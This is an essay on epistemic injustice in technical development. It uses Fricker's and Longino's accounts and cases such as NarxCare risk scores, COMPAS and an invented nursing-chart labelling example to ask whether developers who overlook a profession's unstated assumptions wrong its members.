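# Epistemic injustice in technical development: what happens when developers miss a community's assumptions

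## Epistemic injustice and the unstated assumptions of a profession

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower. The philosopher Miranda Fricker set out the standard account in a 2007 book, and writers on healthcare, education and law have since used the idea. Some philosophers now apply it to artificial intelligence, asking what happens when developers build a tool for a profession, such as nursing or radiology, without learning what its members take for granted.

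A professional community is a group of people who share training or an occupation, along with beliefs and habits that they rarely put into words. A domain expert is a member of the community whose work the developers intend to support or replace. Fricker explains what it is to wrong someone as a knower, which we must understand to judge whether developers wrong these experts. Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, explains how unstated beliefs make a mark on a form count as evidence, which we must understand to judge whether the developers also get the facts wrong.

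### Testimonial injustice

*Testimonial Injustice*, the opening chapter of Fricker (2007), starts from ordinary conversation. A hearer has to decide how far to believe a speaker, usually on the spot, and relies on stereotypes to do so. Many of these are accurate enough. But if a stereotype contains a prejudice against people like the speaker, the hearer gives the speaker less credibility than the evidence warrants. Fricker calls this testimonial injustice. It ethically wrongs the speaker, and the hearer may also miss a piece of knowledge.

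Fricker's main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, Tom Robinson, a young black man, is tried for raping a white girl. The defence shows that whoever beat her led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been disabled since a childhood accident. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. On Fricker's reading, the jurors sincerely believe he is guilty, because their picture of black men prevents them from hearing him as truthful.

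That sincerity is part of the definition. Fricker (2017), in *Evolving concepts of epistemic injustice*, reserves the term for honest misjudgements. Someone who knows that a speaker is right and sets out to discredit them commits a different wrong, which Fricker thinks needs another name. Sincerity does not excuse the jurors, since Fricker considers prejudiced thinking almost always culpable to some degree, as well as very ordinary.

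The jurors' prejudice is an identity prejudice, a judgement about people as members of a social group, held despite counterevidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* illustrates this with a case Fricker took from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in a small rural community believing that women are poor at abstract thinking, and sees no evidence against it there. His belief is false, but he is not irrational to hold it. He then studies beside very capable women at university, and if he still holds the belief after that, he is prejudiced.

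A person can also suffer testimonial injustice without speaking. Fricker and Law, in *Think Interview* (2023), discuss a "pre-emptive" form, in which nobody asks a person for information because prejudice leads people to overlook them as a source. This form matters most for software, since developers who ignore a profession have usually failed to consult its members rather than argued with them.

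### Injustice and innocent error

People often misjudge one another's credibility without prejudice, and Fricker does not count those cases as injustices. She imagines an ethicist who looks up another academic on the web, finds his name under medical sciences, and takes him for a medic. When they meet and he criticises a theory in her specialism, the ethicist gives his opinion less weight than she would give a fellow ethicist's. He is in fact an ethicist employed in a medical department, so he receives less credibility than he deserves, but because of an unlucky mistake rather than prejudice.

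Fricker then changes the story so that the ethicist's web search was hopelessly careless. The ethicist is now at fault as an inquirer, but Fricker still denies that the ethicist has done the man a testimonial injustice, because a stupid mistake does not insult him as a knower. Testimonial injustice requires something ethically bad in the hearer's judgement, which Fricker proposes is prejudice. She grants that the boundary is largely a matter of terminology, and that others may prefer to call innocent errors a weak form of injustice.

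At first sight, a developer who misreads a hospital form because they never asked a nurse about it looks more like the careless ethicist than the jurors. It is disputed whether professionals whom developers ignore can be victims of epistemic injustice. But in two cases in Fricker's chapter, the people disbelieved are academics. In one, the referees of a science journal are dogmatically prejudiced against a certain research method and discount authors who use it. In the other, the scientists at a large conference regard philosophers of science as out of touch and dismiss what they say.

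Both cases are testimonial injustices on Fricker's account, but she calls them "incidental" because the prejudice affects its targets in only one setting. Tom Robinson, by contrast, faced racial prejudice at work, in court and everywhere else, which makes the injustice he suffered "systematic". Systematic injustices are Fricker's central case, because she wants to explain how disbelief fits into wider social injustice. An incidental injustice can still ruin someone's life if it recurs often enough in a project on which that life depends.

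### Hermeneutical injustice

Sometimes the hearer's opinion of the speaker is not the problem, and the words are. Hermeneutical injustice is being unfairly unable to understand or communicate one's experience because shared concepts were formed without people like oneself. ("Hermeneutical" means to do with interpretation.)

Fricker's best-known example is Carmita Wood. *Against hermeneutical gatekeeping* (Clanchy, 2026) retells her story in detail. In 1974 Wood was an administrative assistant in the physics department at Cornell University, where a professor kept putting his hands on her. She saw no way out except to resign, and applied for unemployment benefits. When an official asked why she had left, Wood could not find words for what had happened and said that her reasons were "personal". The official turned her down. She later took the matter to a feminist group, whose members came up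 with the term "sexual harassment", too late to help her claim.

Wood could still have said that the professor flirted too much or made her uncomfortable. Clanchy, following the philosopher Rachel Fraser, explains what was wrong with these phrases by the inferences a listener would draw from them. The official would probably not have concluded from "he flirted excessively" that she was seriously wronged, whereas an official today could easily conclude that from "he sexually harassed me".

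Being unable to explain oneself is a misfortune, but it is not always unfair. Fricker argues that it was unfair in this case because women had been shut out of journalism, politics, law and academia, or kept in junior positions there, and these occupations produce many of the concepts that everyone shares. If women had participated equally, they would probably have named the experience sooner. No individual need be at fault. The official may have sincerely tried to understand, but the obstacle would have remained.

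A group is a victim in this sense when unequal power keeps it from contributing its share to the common stock of concepts. A private vocabulary is not enough. Fricker and Law observe that any group of experts has concepts that only its members fully understand. Nurses and materials scientists, for example, both talk in ways that baffle outsiders, which by itself doesn't show that either group suffers an injustice.

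### Later extensions, and a question of credit

Wood lacked a concept, but Kristie Dotson described people who have the concepts they need and are still not understood, because those in power ignore those concepts and keep using their own. Dotson calls this contributory injustice. It draws on Gaile Pohlhaus Jr.'s *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012), which named "willful hermeneutical ignorance" as a type of injustice missing from Fricker's book. Clanchy describes this ignorance as a deliberate refusal to learn other people's concepts, or to use them as those people do.

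Clanchy's example is Ken Loach's film *I, Daniel Blake*. A carpenter recovering from a heart attack applies for a sickness benefit, and the assessor asks whether he can walk unaided, lift his arms and dial a telephone. He can, so she concludes he is fit for work and will not listen when he tries to explain. Fricker accepts that hearers often collude in their own ignorance, but thinks such denial is "not quite on purpose".

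Elizabeth Anderson shifted attention from hearers to institutions. In her example, as Fricker reports it, a court calls expert witnesses from a list that nobody has updated for years, so the same white men keep testifying and other qualified people go unheard. Fricker adds that this may be no one's fault. Anderson also points to a "shared reality bias", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the tendency of people who often deal with one another to converge in their judgements. This convergence helps a group working on a common problem, but it does harm when groups live and work apart along lines of social inequality, because the better-placed group then cannot make sense of what the other knows. Anderson's remedy is to integrate the groups.

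If Anderson is right, an injustice can occur even when developers act in good faith. To judge whether one has occurred, we would also need to know how the developers came to work apart from the experts, and whether that separation follows a social inequality or only a division of labour.

Whether Fricker originated the ideas in this literature is contested. According to a note in *Resisting Epistemic Oppression*, the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins cautioned in 2017 against saying that Fricker "first theorized" or "coined" its terms, since such statements can do a further injustice to scholar-activists. Black feminist writers had set out similar themes much earlier. Vivian May has argued that Anna Julia Cooper anticipated the concept in the 1890s by writing that Black women did not receive full recognition as knowers. Clanchy records a sharper complaint, that members of dominant groups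 appropriated the concepts from marginalised ones, and thinks the philosopher Veli Mitova has done much to allay it. The definitions don't depend on who gets the credit, but the dispute is awkward for a theory about overlooked knowledge.

### Background assumptions

Longino's argument in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) is about evidence rather than injustice. She holds that no observation supports a hypothesis by itself. Someone who believes that measles causes red spots will take such spots on a child's stomach as evidence of measles. A parent who believes that strawberries give this child a rash will take the same spots as evidence that the child has eaten strawberries. Data D therefore support hypothesis H only given assumptions A. If A changes, the same D may support a different hypothesis or none.

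Longino gives the example of chipped stones from early human sites, which were consistent with two accounts of human evolution. Anthropologists who assumed that male hunting drove human evolution interpreted the stones as hunting tools, while those who gave the central role to women's gathering interpreted them as tools for digging up and preparing plants.

A background assumption is an unstated belief or convention that a community relies on when it takes a piece of data as evidence for something. It usually stays unstated because everyone in the community already holds it and newcomers pick it up by doing the work. Longino concluded that a community needs criticism from people who do not share its assumptions, since its own members can hardly see them. In software, an outsider may misunderstand a convention that any insider could have explained, or may notice that the insiders have been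 wrong for years.

Developers have background assumptions too. Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, examined techniques that measure how much each input matters to a model. They found that papers introducing these techniques call certain mathematical properties "desirable" without saying for whom or for what purpose. They trace the field's emphasis on predictive accuracy partly to the statistician Leo Breiman, who put accurate prediction ahead of modelling the process that produced the data. Breiman's critics disagreed, but his view prevailed. Developers trained since then may never have heard a defence of this preference or realised that it needed one.

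### An invented example: 100 nursing charts

Suppose nurses on a hospital ward keep a chart for each patient, with a box for skin condition that, by convention, they leave blank when the skin is normal. In 100 charts, 60 boxes are blank and 40 are filled. Of the filled boxes, 20 record a problem and 20 record a check that found nothing wrong, perhaps because a doctor asked for the check. A nurse reading the charts counts 20 problems among 100 patients, a rate of 20%.

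A developer wants to use machine learning to build a system that identifies patients with skin problems. A program works through many past cases, called the training data, and adjusts itself until its outputs match the recorded answers as closely as it can, so the developer does not write the rules. The answer that the developer treats as correct for each case, in training or testing, is called the ground truth label. On this ward the label is "problem" or "no problem", and the developer copies it from the box.

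Sixty charts have nothing to copy, so their cells are empty. Data analysts commonly assume that an empty cell means someone failed to record an existing value, and one routine treatment is to drop the case. The developer drops these 60 charts and keeps the other 40, of which 20 show a problem, so the rate becomes 50%.

| What a blank box means | Patients with a problem | Patients counted | Problem rate |
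|---|---|---|---|
| The skin is normal (the nurses' convention) | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| The entry is missing, so drop the chart | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Nobody looked | between 20 and 80 | 100 | between 20% and 80% |

The last row describes a different ward, where nurses leave the box blank if they have not examined the skin. The 60 unexamined patients there might all be well or all have sores, so a confident answer of 20% would be a mistake. The charts from the two wards look the same. In Longino's terms, the charts are D, the meaning of a blank is A, and the problem rate is the hypothesis, which changes with A.

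The developer's own tests may not expose the error. Suppose the finished system flags 80% of patients who have a problem and 20% of those who do not. The developer tests it on 40 more charts prepared in the same way, so that, as before, half show a problem. The system flags 16 of the 20 patients with a problem and 4 of the 20 without, so 16 of its 20 flags, or 80%, are right.

Then the ward starts to use it on 100 patients, of whom 20 have a problem. The system flags 16 of those 20. It also flags a fifth of the 80 healthy patients, which is another 16. Now only half of its 32 flags are right. Its overall accuracy is still 80%, exactly as in the tests, but a nurse who has read the test report and trusts a flag four times in five will trust it too much. (The arithmetic assumes that patients with blank boxes look to the system like patients whose boxes record a normal check. On a real ward they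 might not.)

This system is misleading, meaning that its outputs lead users to false beliefs about the case at hand, even if it scores well on its developers' tests. The tests could not reveal the fault because the developer had interpreted the blanks in the test charts the same way.

The label was also a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what one wants to know. The developer wanted to know about patients' skin but had only what nurses wrote about it. Most training data contain such proxies, and many work well enough. This one failed because nurses followed a convention about when to write anything, and nobody on the developer's side knew it. One sentence from a nurse would have corrected the count, though an expert's knowledge does not always fit into a sentence, as the reading of X-rays shows.

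### Three positions

The patients and nurses on this ward have a worse tool than they might have had. People disagree about whether the developer has also wronged the nurses, and about whether deferring to them is the right policy in general.

Some philosophers hold that developers who overlook a profession's knowledge commit an epistemic injustice against its members, even if they mean no harm.

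Their critics reply that such neglect is an error, possibly a negligent and dangerous one, but that it is an injustice to the experts only if it results from prejudice or unfair exclusion.

A third group argues that developers are sometimes justified in setting a profession's assumptions aside, because those assumptions may be wrong and a system built on them would repeat the mistake.

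## The case that overlooked experts are wronged

Philosophers who hold that developers can wrong a community by overlooking its knowledge have argued mainly from cases in which an institution trusts a computer's output over a prisoner, a patient, a doctor or the head of a university department. Together, their writings support a five-step argument.

1. A community has knowledge that bears on a system's task, and the developers lack it.
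2. The developers still decide what counts as data, which labels the system learns from and what its output means.
3. The community has no part in those decisions because it has less power than the people who make them.
4. The developers, or the institution that uses the system, therefore wrong the community's members as knowers.
5. People who depend on the community, such as a doctor's patients, suffer as well, because they get worse decisions.

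The case depends mostly on the claim about power. Fricker does not count mere carelessness as an injustice, so defenders of this view have to show that the omission follows a difference in standing.

### A head of department and a ranking system

*Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies* (Symons and Alvarado, 2022) argues that professionals have knowledge that a system can miss, and that ignoring it can wrong them. In its hypothetical example, a university dean must decide whether to make a counter-offer to an art historian whom another university wants to hire. The dean consults commercial software that rates academics by their publications, citations, prizes and grants. According to the software, the art historian's departure would not affect the university's reputation. The head of the art history department insists that it would be a serious loss, but the dean follows the software.

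The head of department knows that art historians give citations little weight, that essays in exhibition catalogues can count for a lot, and that work from decades ago may still matter. Symons and Alvarado say that products of this kind commonly ignore such differences between disciplines. The art historian has four essays in edited volumes or catalogues and three highly cited articles that are four years old, which is a good record by her field's standards. Those standards are background assumptions in Longino's sense. Because the vendor keeps its methods secret, the head of department cannot identify which criterion went wrong.

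Symons and Alvarado grant that if the software really were the better judge, the dean would do no wrong and the head of department ought to defer. To show the injustice when the software is not the better judge, they replace it with a consultant who knows nothing about art history and arrives with a checklist and a calculator. If the dean took the consultant's total over a staff expert's word, the mistake would be obvious, and the head of department could at least dispute the consultant's criteria. Symons and Alvarado conclude that the dean has committed a testimonial injustice, "albeit a relatively mild one".

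Fricker would look for a prejudice against art historians, whereas Symons and Alvarado look for standing wrongly lowered because of a "marginal or subordinate social position". A head of department is subordinate to a dean, so this wider definition allows well-paid professionals to count as victims even if nobody thinks badly of art historians. It still requires proof that the head's position led the dean to discount their word. The dean may have preferred the software because it seemed objective, and might have preferred it to the word of an equal too. Since the case is invented, only interviews with real developers and managers could show which motive is common.

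### Epistemic harm and other harms

Much criticism of data science concerns biased data, or software that treats one group worse than another. Symons and Alvarado think that epistemic harm is separate, because a person can suffer it without losing anything else. They illustrate this with *Everybody Hates Chris*, a television comedy based on the life of the comedian Chris Rock. A teacher assumes that Chris, a black pupil at a mostly white school, is less able than his classmates, and gives him extra help. She also applies on his behalf for a scholarship for the children of single parents who rent their homes. She answers "Sure you do" when Chris tells her that he has two parents and that they own their house.

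The teacher has wronged Chris even though he has received more than his classmates. Symons and Alvarado call this kind of wrong discriminatory, whereas an unfair share of schooling or information would be a distributive wrong. The two usually occur together, but they do not have to. Members of an overlooked profession could therefore have a complaint even if they lost no money or work because of a system.

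In their view, data science adds opacity, meaning that the people a system affects cannot find out how it reached a result. The method may be a trade secret, or the calculation may be too complex for anyone to follow. Their main real-world example is Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in New York with a model record of rehabilitation. The parole board denied him parole, citing his score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. Its owners treat the weight of each input as a trade secret. Rodriguez compared his answers and score with those of other prisoners and worked out that one question had probably raised his score. His supervisor agreed and wrote to the prison authorities asking for a reassessment, but nothing changed.

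Symons and Alvarado see a hermeneutical injustice in Rodriguez's inability to understand what had happened to him. They add that the authorities gave his supervisor less credibility than the software. The parole board could not see inside COMPAS either, but they consider the harm to its members modest and no injustice, since the members used the program voluntarily and it did not decide their own future. So two people can be equally ignorant of how a system works, and only the one subject to its results is a victim. (Symons and Alvarado acknowledge that they cannot confirm Rodriguez's guess about the question, because they have no access to the program.)

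### Epistemic calcification

In *Contributory Injustice, Epistemic Calcification, and the Use of AI Systems in Healthcare*, Hardalupas (2024) argues that AI worsens what Dotson calls contributory injustice. The argument includes the fullest defence of the claim that developers decide what counts as data, a label or an output.

Hardalupas calls it "epistemic calcification" when an institution's way of understanding a problem hardens into a fixed framework. Dotson had pointed out that dominant ways of thinking are often resilient, meaning they can absorb new facts without changing their structure. A calcified framework adapts badly but stays dominant because people have built it into forms, databases and software that are hard to change. In a census, for example, officials choose the categories, people describe themselves in those terms because the form offers no others, and other public bodies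 then adopt the same categories.

Developers who train a system on labelled examples do something similar. Suppose they build a program to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. They decide which conditions the program can recognise, and by using only photographs they treat a picture as enough for a diagnosis. This leaves out the skin's texture and how it feels to the patient. Collecting photographs of more kinds of skin may reduce bias, but it does not supply that missing information. Once the program is in use, its makers have a reason to sell it unchanged in as many places as possible, hospitals are slow to replace old software, and staff tend to rely too much on automated results.

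Hardalupas applies this to a program that American hospitals used to select the patients with the greatest need for extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed in 2019. The program used healthcare costs as a proxy for need. Providers spend less on Black patients, so the program underestimated how ill they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Hardalupas argues that the cost proxy favoured groups whose illnesses reliably lead to spending, and that patients had no way to contribute their own understanding of what they needed.

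Obermeyer's team reduced the bias by 84% by using a label that combined predictions of health and cost. Hardalupas replies that some bias remained and that patients still had no say. But developers can change a label on their own, so the case is better evidence that developers' choices matter than that patients must share in making them.

Autism diagnosis fits the theory more closely. Hardalupas draws on Os Keyes, who found that researchers developing diagnostic AI portrayed autistic people as socially abnormal and lacking self-understanding. The researchers gave more weight to the views of caregivers and health professionals. Autistic people have their own accounts of autism that do not treat it as a pathology, and a tool built on the medical account leaves those accounts out.

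Health professionals are on the dominant side in that example. Hardalupas complains that writers on medical AI worry about doctors losing authority but rarely about patients, who are at least as likely to bear the consequences. This complicates any defence of overlooked professions, since developers may ignore doctors who ignore their patients.

Herzog and Branford (2025) argue in *Relational Ethics and Structural Epistemic Injustice of AI in Medicine* that decision-support systems risk excluding both patients and medical staff from exchanges that good medicine needs, about how a patient lives, what the patient values, what good health is and how to live with a disease. Such a system stands between patients, staff and medical research, so its design affects what each of them can contribute. Herzog and Branford consider the exclusion structural, which would explain how it can occur without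 anyone intending it.

Herzog and Branford also conclude that a concern for including people as knowers should guide developers from the time they conceive AI tools. They dispute some people's expectation that doctors will soon have an obligation to use these tools because they will be the state of the art in diagnosis.

### NarxCare

Defenders of this view have examined one real case in detail. In the 1990s, American authorities began using electronic databases, called prescription drug monitoring programs, to record who received opioids and other controlled drugs. As the opioid crisis grew, many adopted software that turns a patient's record into a risk score. The dominant product is NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss). The philosopher Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, argues that the use of NarxCare wrongs patients and, to a lesser degree, their doctors.

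The score appears in the patient's record, where doctors and pharmacists can see it, and purports to show how likely the patient is to misuse opioids. Pozzi relies on the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva for a list of what goes into it. The list includes the number of prescribers and specialists a patient has seen, the method of payment, the distance the patient travelled to a doctor or pharmacy, criminal history, and a history of sexual abuse or other trauma. The company has not fully disclosed its sources or how it weights them, so outsiders can neither confirm the list nor check the results.

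Several of these inputs are evidence of misuse only if we make a further assumption. A person who sees many doctors and travels far may be "doctor shopping" (going from one doctor to another to obtain drugs). But people in rural areas travel far to any pharmacy, and people with complicated illnesses see many specialists. A doctor who knows the patient may be able to tell which explanation is right, but cannot enter that knowledge into the software.

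Pozzi's main example is Kathryn, whom the journalist Maia Szalavitz wrote about in *Wired* in 2021. Kathryn has endometriosis, which causes severe abdominal pain that she mostly controlled with oral opioids. In July 2020 she was in hospital with severe pain, and staff discharged her while she was still unwell, mentioning the high risk scores in her chart. Her gynaecologist stopped treating her, and pharmacies refused to serve her. Kathryn later worked out that medicines for her sick pets had gone onto her record and raised the score, but she found no way to clear it.

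### How a score can outweigh a patient and a doctor

Chronic pain, unlike a broken bone, often leaves nothing for a doctor to see, so the doctor must decide whether to believe the patient. People make such judgements using what Fricker calls markers of trustworthiness, features they take as signs that a speaker is reliable, such as being a gentleman in seventeenth-century England. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, argues that doctors now treat the risk score as such a marker, and that patients with high scores suffer testimonial injustice as a result.

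She thinks the score is a bad marker because it rests on population-wide correlations, which may not hold for the person being scored. Some of these correlations also reflect existing inequality. If criminal history raises the score, for instance, the score will count against racial minorities, whom American police watch more closely.

Pozzi accepts that doctors may act on their distrust of a patient when they have a valid reason for it. In her dissertation, *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare* (2024), she notes that a score can affect a patient's credibility whether or not it is accurate. But by her standard, an accurate score might sometimes be a valid reason for doubt, so the charge of injustice depends partly on how accurate the scores are.

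Pozzi also finds a hermeneutical injustice, which she traces to "automated hermeneutical appropriation". She means that a system establishes the meaning of a shared concept without human oversight, which makes it harder for people to understand one another. Unlike Carmita Wood, Kathryn and her doctor have the word they need, "addiction", and it has a medical definition. But the software sorts patients by its own criteria, which neither of them can see or change, and people then treat a high score as if it meant addiction in the medical sense. According to Oliva, the software counts as effective if doctors write fewer opioid prescriptions, whatever happens to the patients' pain or mental health.

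Pozzi calls such a case an injustice only if three conditions hold. The system's authority must be unjustified, unlike that of a doctor who interprets a scan after years of training. That authority must hinder understanding and communication between doctor and patient. And this must disadvantage people, particularly those who already have little say, such as patients with a stigmatised condition.

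Fricker hoped that an attentive and sympathetic listener could partly make up for a hermeneutical injustice. Pozzi answers that the doctor in this case is not free to do so. NarxCare's maker says the scores are meant to aid medical decisions and that nobody should refuse medication because of a score alone. But a doctor who prescribes opioids to a patient with a high score risks being seen as an overprescriber and even losing their licence. Depending on the state, the database may also alert health or law enforcement agencies to suspicious prescribing.

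Doctors are therefore responsible for decisions whose grounds they cannot examine. Pozzi concludes that they too suffer epistemic injustice to some extent. She draws on the philosopher Morten Byskov's condition that victims must have a stake in the decisions they cannot influence. She adds that doctors' position is not comparable with that of patients, since doctors still belong to a privileged group.

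### What is documented about NarxCare

Researchers have shown that clinicians act on the prescription databases. In a 2017 study by Leichtling and colleagues, clinicians said that if a new patient's profile worried them, they prescribed only for acute conditions they could verify. Hildebran and colleagues interviewed clinicians for two earlier studies. One clinician kept the database secret from patients "as much as possible", while another would leave the room to fetch the report and then confront patients who seemed to be lying. Pozzi also cites a 2021 review by Picco and colleagues as showing that the programs led doctors to turn away considerably more patients.

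These findings do not clearly concern risk scores. The clinicians Hildebran's team interviewed were discussing reports from the database. In 2023, Pozzi described Leichtling's interviewees as clinicians using monitoring programs, but Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, describe them as using automated risk scores. For a doctor, reading a list of past prescriptions is different from seeing only a number, so the interviews are at best indirect evidence about NarxCare.

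Kathryn's case is direct evidence, but it is only one case. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio also cite research in which 20% of patients flagged for apparent doctor and pharmacy shopping had a cancer diagnosis. The finding is a good reason to distrust doctor shopping as a sign of misuse, but it does not provide an error rate for NarxCare. Outside researchers have evaluated a different product, the Opioid Risk Score from the health software company Epic, with discouraging results, according to Filter's *Primary Care "Opioid Risk Scores" Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*.

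There is some evidence of pressure on doctors. A group of clinicians wrote in 2024 that fear of criminal liability could compromise their care of patients when it conflicts with their best judgement. The pressure varies by state. Pozzi, drawing on publications from 2017 and 2018, reports that 13 states required health workers to consult the databases, while doctors in other states did so only in suspicious cases. Any claim about how often the score leads a doctor to disbelieve a patient they would otherwise have believed is conjecture, and critics have asked for evidence.

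### How patients and clinicians lose their say

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that for people to keep meaningful control over medical AI, a system and the institution around it must respond to the reasons of the people it concerns, including patients' values and doctors' professional judgement. A system cannot respond to reasons that nobody gets to express. They describe three mechanisms that exclude patients' reasons.

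Under the "objectification constraint", clinicians treat a patient as a source of data rather than someone with something to tell them. They run tests and consult the score without asking the patient. Kathryn, for example, was discharged without being given a chance to explain. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio accept that this matters less in some fields, such as radiology, where a patient's own account may play a minor part.

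Under the "capacity constraint," which takes effect later, patients whose doctors repeatedly dismiss them may lose confidence in what they know and become less able to contribute. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio compare this with the philosopher Iris Marion Young's argument that girls throw a ball differently from boys because they have absorbed social expectations about how girls should move.

A patient under the "self-silencing constraint" can still speak but decides not to. Dotson called this testimonial smothering, in which speakers limit their testimony to what they think the audience can understand. A patient who expects the doctor to trust the score may answer yes or no to questions about symptoms and leave out the rest.

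The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. Kathryn's story supports the first, and the interviews with clinicians make the loss of confidence plausible. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio say only that it is "not too far-fetched to assume" that patients silence themselves. Such silence would be hard to detect, which is a reason to look for it but not evidence that it happens.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that AI usually reinforces the power people already have, but sometimes creates new vulnerabilities, even among highly trained specialists with recognised standing. Doctors are legally safer if they follow the score than if they trust their own expertise. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio liken this to the assembly line, through which managers controlled factory workers in the twentieth century, although doctors lose the power to make their expertise count. Following the political philosopher Michael Walzer,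 they call it an injustice to judge one sphere of life by the standards of another, as when managers judge medical care by its cost-efficiency.

This is the best answer to anyone who doubts that doctors can be victims, because it identifies who has power over them. But much of that power comes from the rules on prescribing. Without the threat to their licences, doctors could disregard a NarxCare score. NarxCare is therefore a clearer example of an institution subordinating experts to software than of developers wronging experts by failing to learn from them.

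Pozzi and Santoni de Sio also think inviting experts or patients into a project is not enough. Designers may collect people's knowledge and fit it to a problem the designers have already defined. They may also discard whatever does not match their own assumptions or technical language.

### Kinds of wrong

These authors use several names for the wrongs they describe, and Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, tries to classify them. The table applies some of his categories to the cases above. The data labelling example is his own.

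| Kind of wrong | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testimonial injustice | Prejudice leads hearers to give a speaker too little credibility | A doctor believes a risk score over the patient |
| Hermeneutical injustice | People unfairly lack the means to understand or explain their experience | Rodriguez cannot make sense of his COMPAS score |
| Participatory injustice | Others bar someone from taking part in an inquiry | Staff discharge Kathryn without hearing her |
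| Contributory injustice | People in power ignore concepts that others already have | Developers build autism tools on the medical account alone |
| Epistemic labour invalidation | Others use someone's intellectual work but hide or undervalue it | Workers in poorer countries label training data without due credit |
| Epistemic domination | One party can control what evidence another has | A company keeps the workings of its score secret |

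Mollema also distinguishes wrongs by their extent. A wrong may occur between two people or between two classes of people, and it may be a single incident or part of the structure of society. In his example, someone has washed the dishes and can prove it, but his housemate refuses to believe him because "he never cleans up". The housemate treats him unfairly as a knower, even if no social group is involved. But the housemate is prejudiced, as in Fricker's incidental cases, so the example does not show that every oversight is an injustice.

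The case of the nurses who leave a box blank when a patient's skin is normal could fit more than one of these headings, depending on facts the example left open. If the hospital kept them off the project because nurses rank below doctors and managers, they suffered a participatory injustice. If a nurse explained the convention and the developer went on dropping the blank charts, the injustice was contributory. But the developer may never have thought to ask, and would have made the same mistake with charts filled in by surgeons.

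## The case that neglect is an error but not an injustice

A developer who would misread a surgeon's chart in the same way as a nurse's has shown no particular disrespect for nurses. Critics of the injustice view use cases like this to argue that, although the developer should have asked someone, failing to ask is not enough to wrong anyone as a knower.

Outsiders to a profession normally don't know its conventions, so we don't need contempt to explain their ignorance. Ignorance and prejudice also call for different remedies. Talking with a nurse would teach a team what a blank box means, but a team that looks down on nurses might learn nothing from it. And if people call every misunderstanding an injustice, the word loses its force in cases like Tom Robinson's. The critics conclude that anyone who alleges an injustice has to supply evidence of it.

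### Two demands for evidence

The philosopher Patrik Hummel (2026) argues in *Privilege Under Review* that anyone who alleges epistemic injustice in medical AI must show both that an injustice is present and that it makes the system undesirable, all things considered.

To meet the first demand, an accuser has to know why people discounted a speaker. If a doctor believes a program over a patient, the cause may be automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on automated results. Researchers have studied this bias far more than prejudice in this setting. A doctor with it might override a colleague or their own first impression just as readily. Hummel considers this a bad way to form beliefs, but an epistemic injustice only if it results from prejudice or from something else that a theory of epistemic injustice counts as unjust, such as the institutional failures that Anderson describes. An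 accuser who alleged hermeneutical injustice instead would still have to know the cause. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, identity prejudice is the main cause there too, although it may lie in society's shared concepts rather than in any one person.

A speaker may also deserve little credibility, and nobody wrongs a known liar by doubting them. Byskov (2020), in *What Makes Epistemic Injustice an "Injustice"?*, argues that people suffer an epistemic injustice only if they have knowledge relevant to the decision. Airline passengers care a great deal about how the pilot flies, but most know nothing about flying, so a pilot who ignores their advice does them no injustice.

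Coady (2010), in *Two concepts of epistemic injustice*, considers a society that unjustly denies a group education, leaving its members ignorant or mistaken about some question. Given their ignorance, he writes, it is "just as well" if others do not give them much credibility on it. His preferred solution is to separate the questions on which a group is ignorant from those on which others wrongly disbelieve it. For example, if a hospital never gave its nurses a chance to learn statistics, a developer could reasonably give little weight to their views on algorithms, but would have no excuse for ignoring what they say about their own charts.

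Overlooked experts can therefore usually meet Byskov's condition on questions about their own conventions, but they may fail it on questions they answer badly. Hummel imagines a program that predicts addiction so accurately that the estimates of doctors and patients add nothing. Doctors and patients might then have no relevant knowledge on that narrow question for anyone to ignore. Hummel accepts that NarxCare is not like this and does involve an injustice. However, the evidence cited is that the score is inaccurate and hard for clinicians to avoid, which is not yet evidence of prejudice.

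Hummel wants researchers to compare each system's accuracy and effect on care with those of the people whose judgement it would replace. But as with the blank boxes, a developer who has misread the charts will mark both the system and the nurses against the same wrong answers. Hummel's distinction between two stages partly addresses this problem. People first construct a medical problem, by deciding what counts as a disease or which outcome to aim for, and then look for tools to solve it. Relative accuracy matters at the second stage. At the first, people can lose their say in these decisions, and a tool can even change the goal, as when a program reduces prescribing and a clinic comes to treat fewer prescriptions as the aim. The meaning of a blank box is a first-stage question, so developers cannot settle it with a high score on a later test.

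### When an injustice might be worth accepting

Hummel's second demand applies even to a proven injustice. Medical ethics has several principles, including justice, respect for patients' choices, doing good and avoiding harm, and none always takes precedence. For example, doctors accept a competent patient's refusal of chemotherapy near the end of life even if they expect the refusal to do harm. They reach such decisions by reflective equilibrium, adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Hummel argues that this process could sometimes permit some epistemic injustice for the sake of something more important.

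A hospital might be right to use a sepsis alarm that saves many lives, even if its developers treated the ward's nurses with contempt. But the nurses would still have a complaint, and the hospital might owe them an apology and a part in designing the next version. The alarm's benefits bear on whether to use it, but they can't show that neglecting the nurses was merely an error.

Hummel also concedes that asking for evidence can be unjust. People with fibromyalgia have lasting symptoms that established tests do not detect. If researchers investigating whether medicine ignores patients' knowledge accepted only what such tests can detect, they would exclude what these patients know. Hummel proposes widening what counts as evidence, since nobody can do without evidence altogether.

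### A literature built on cases

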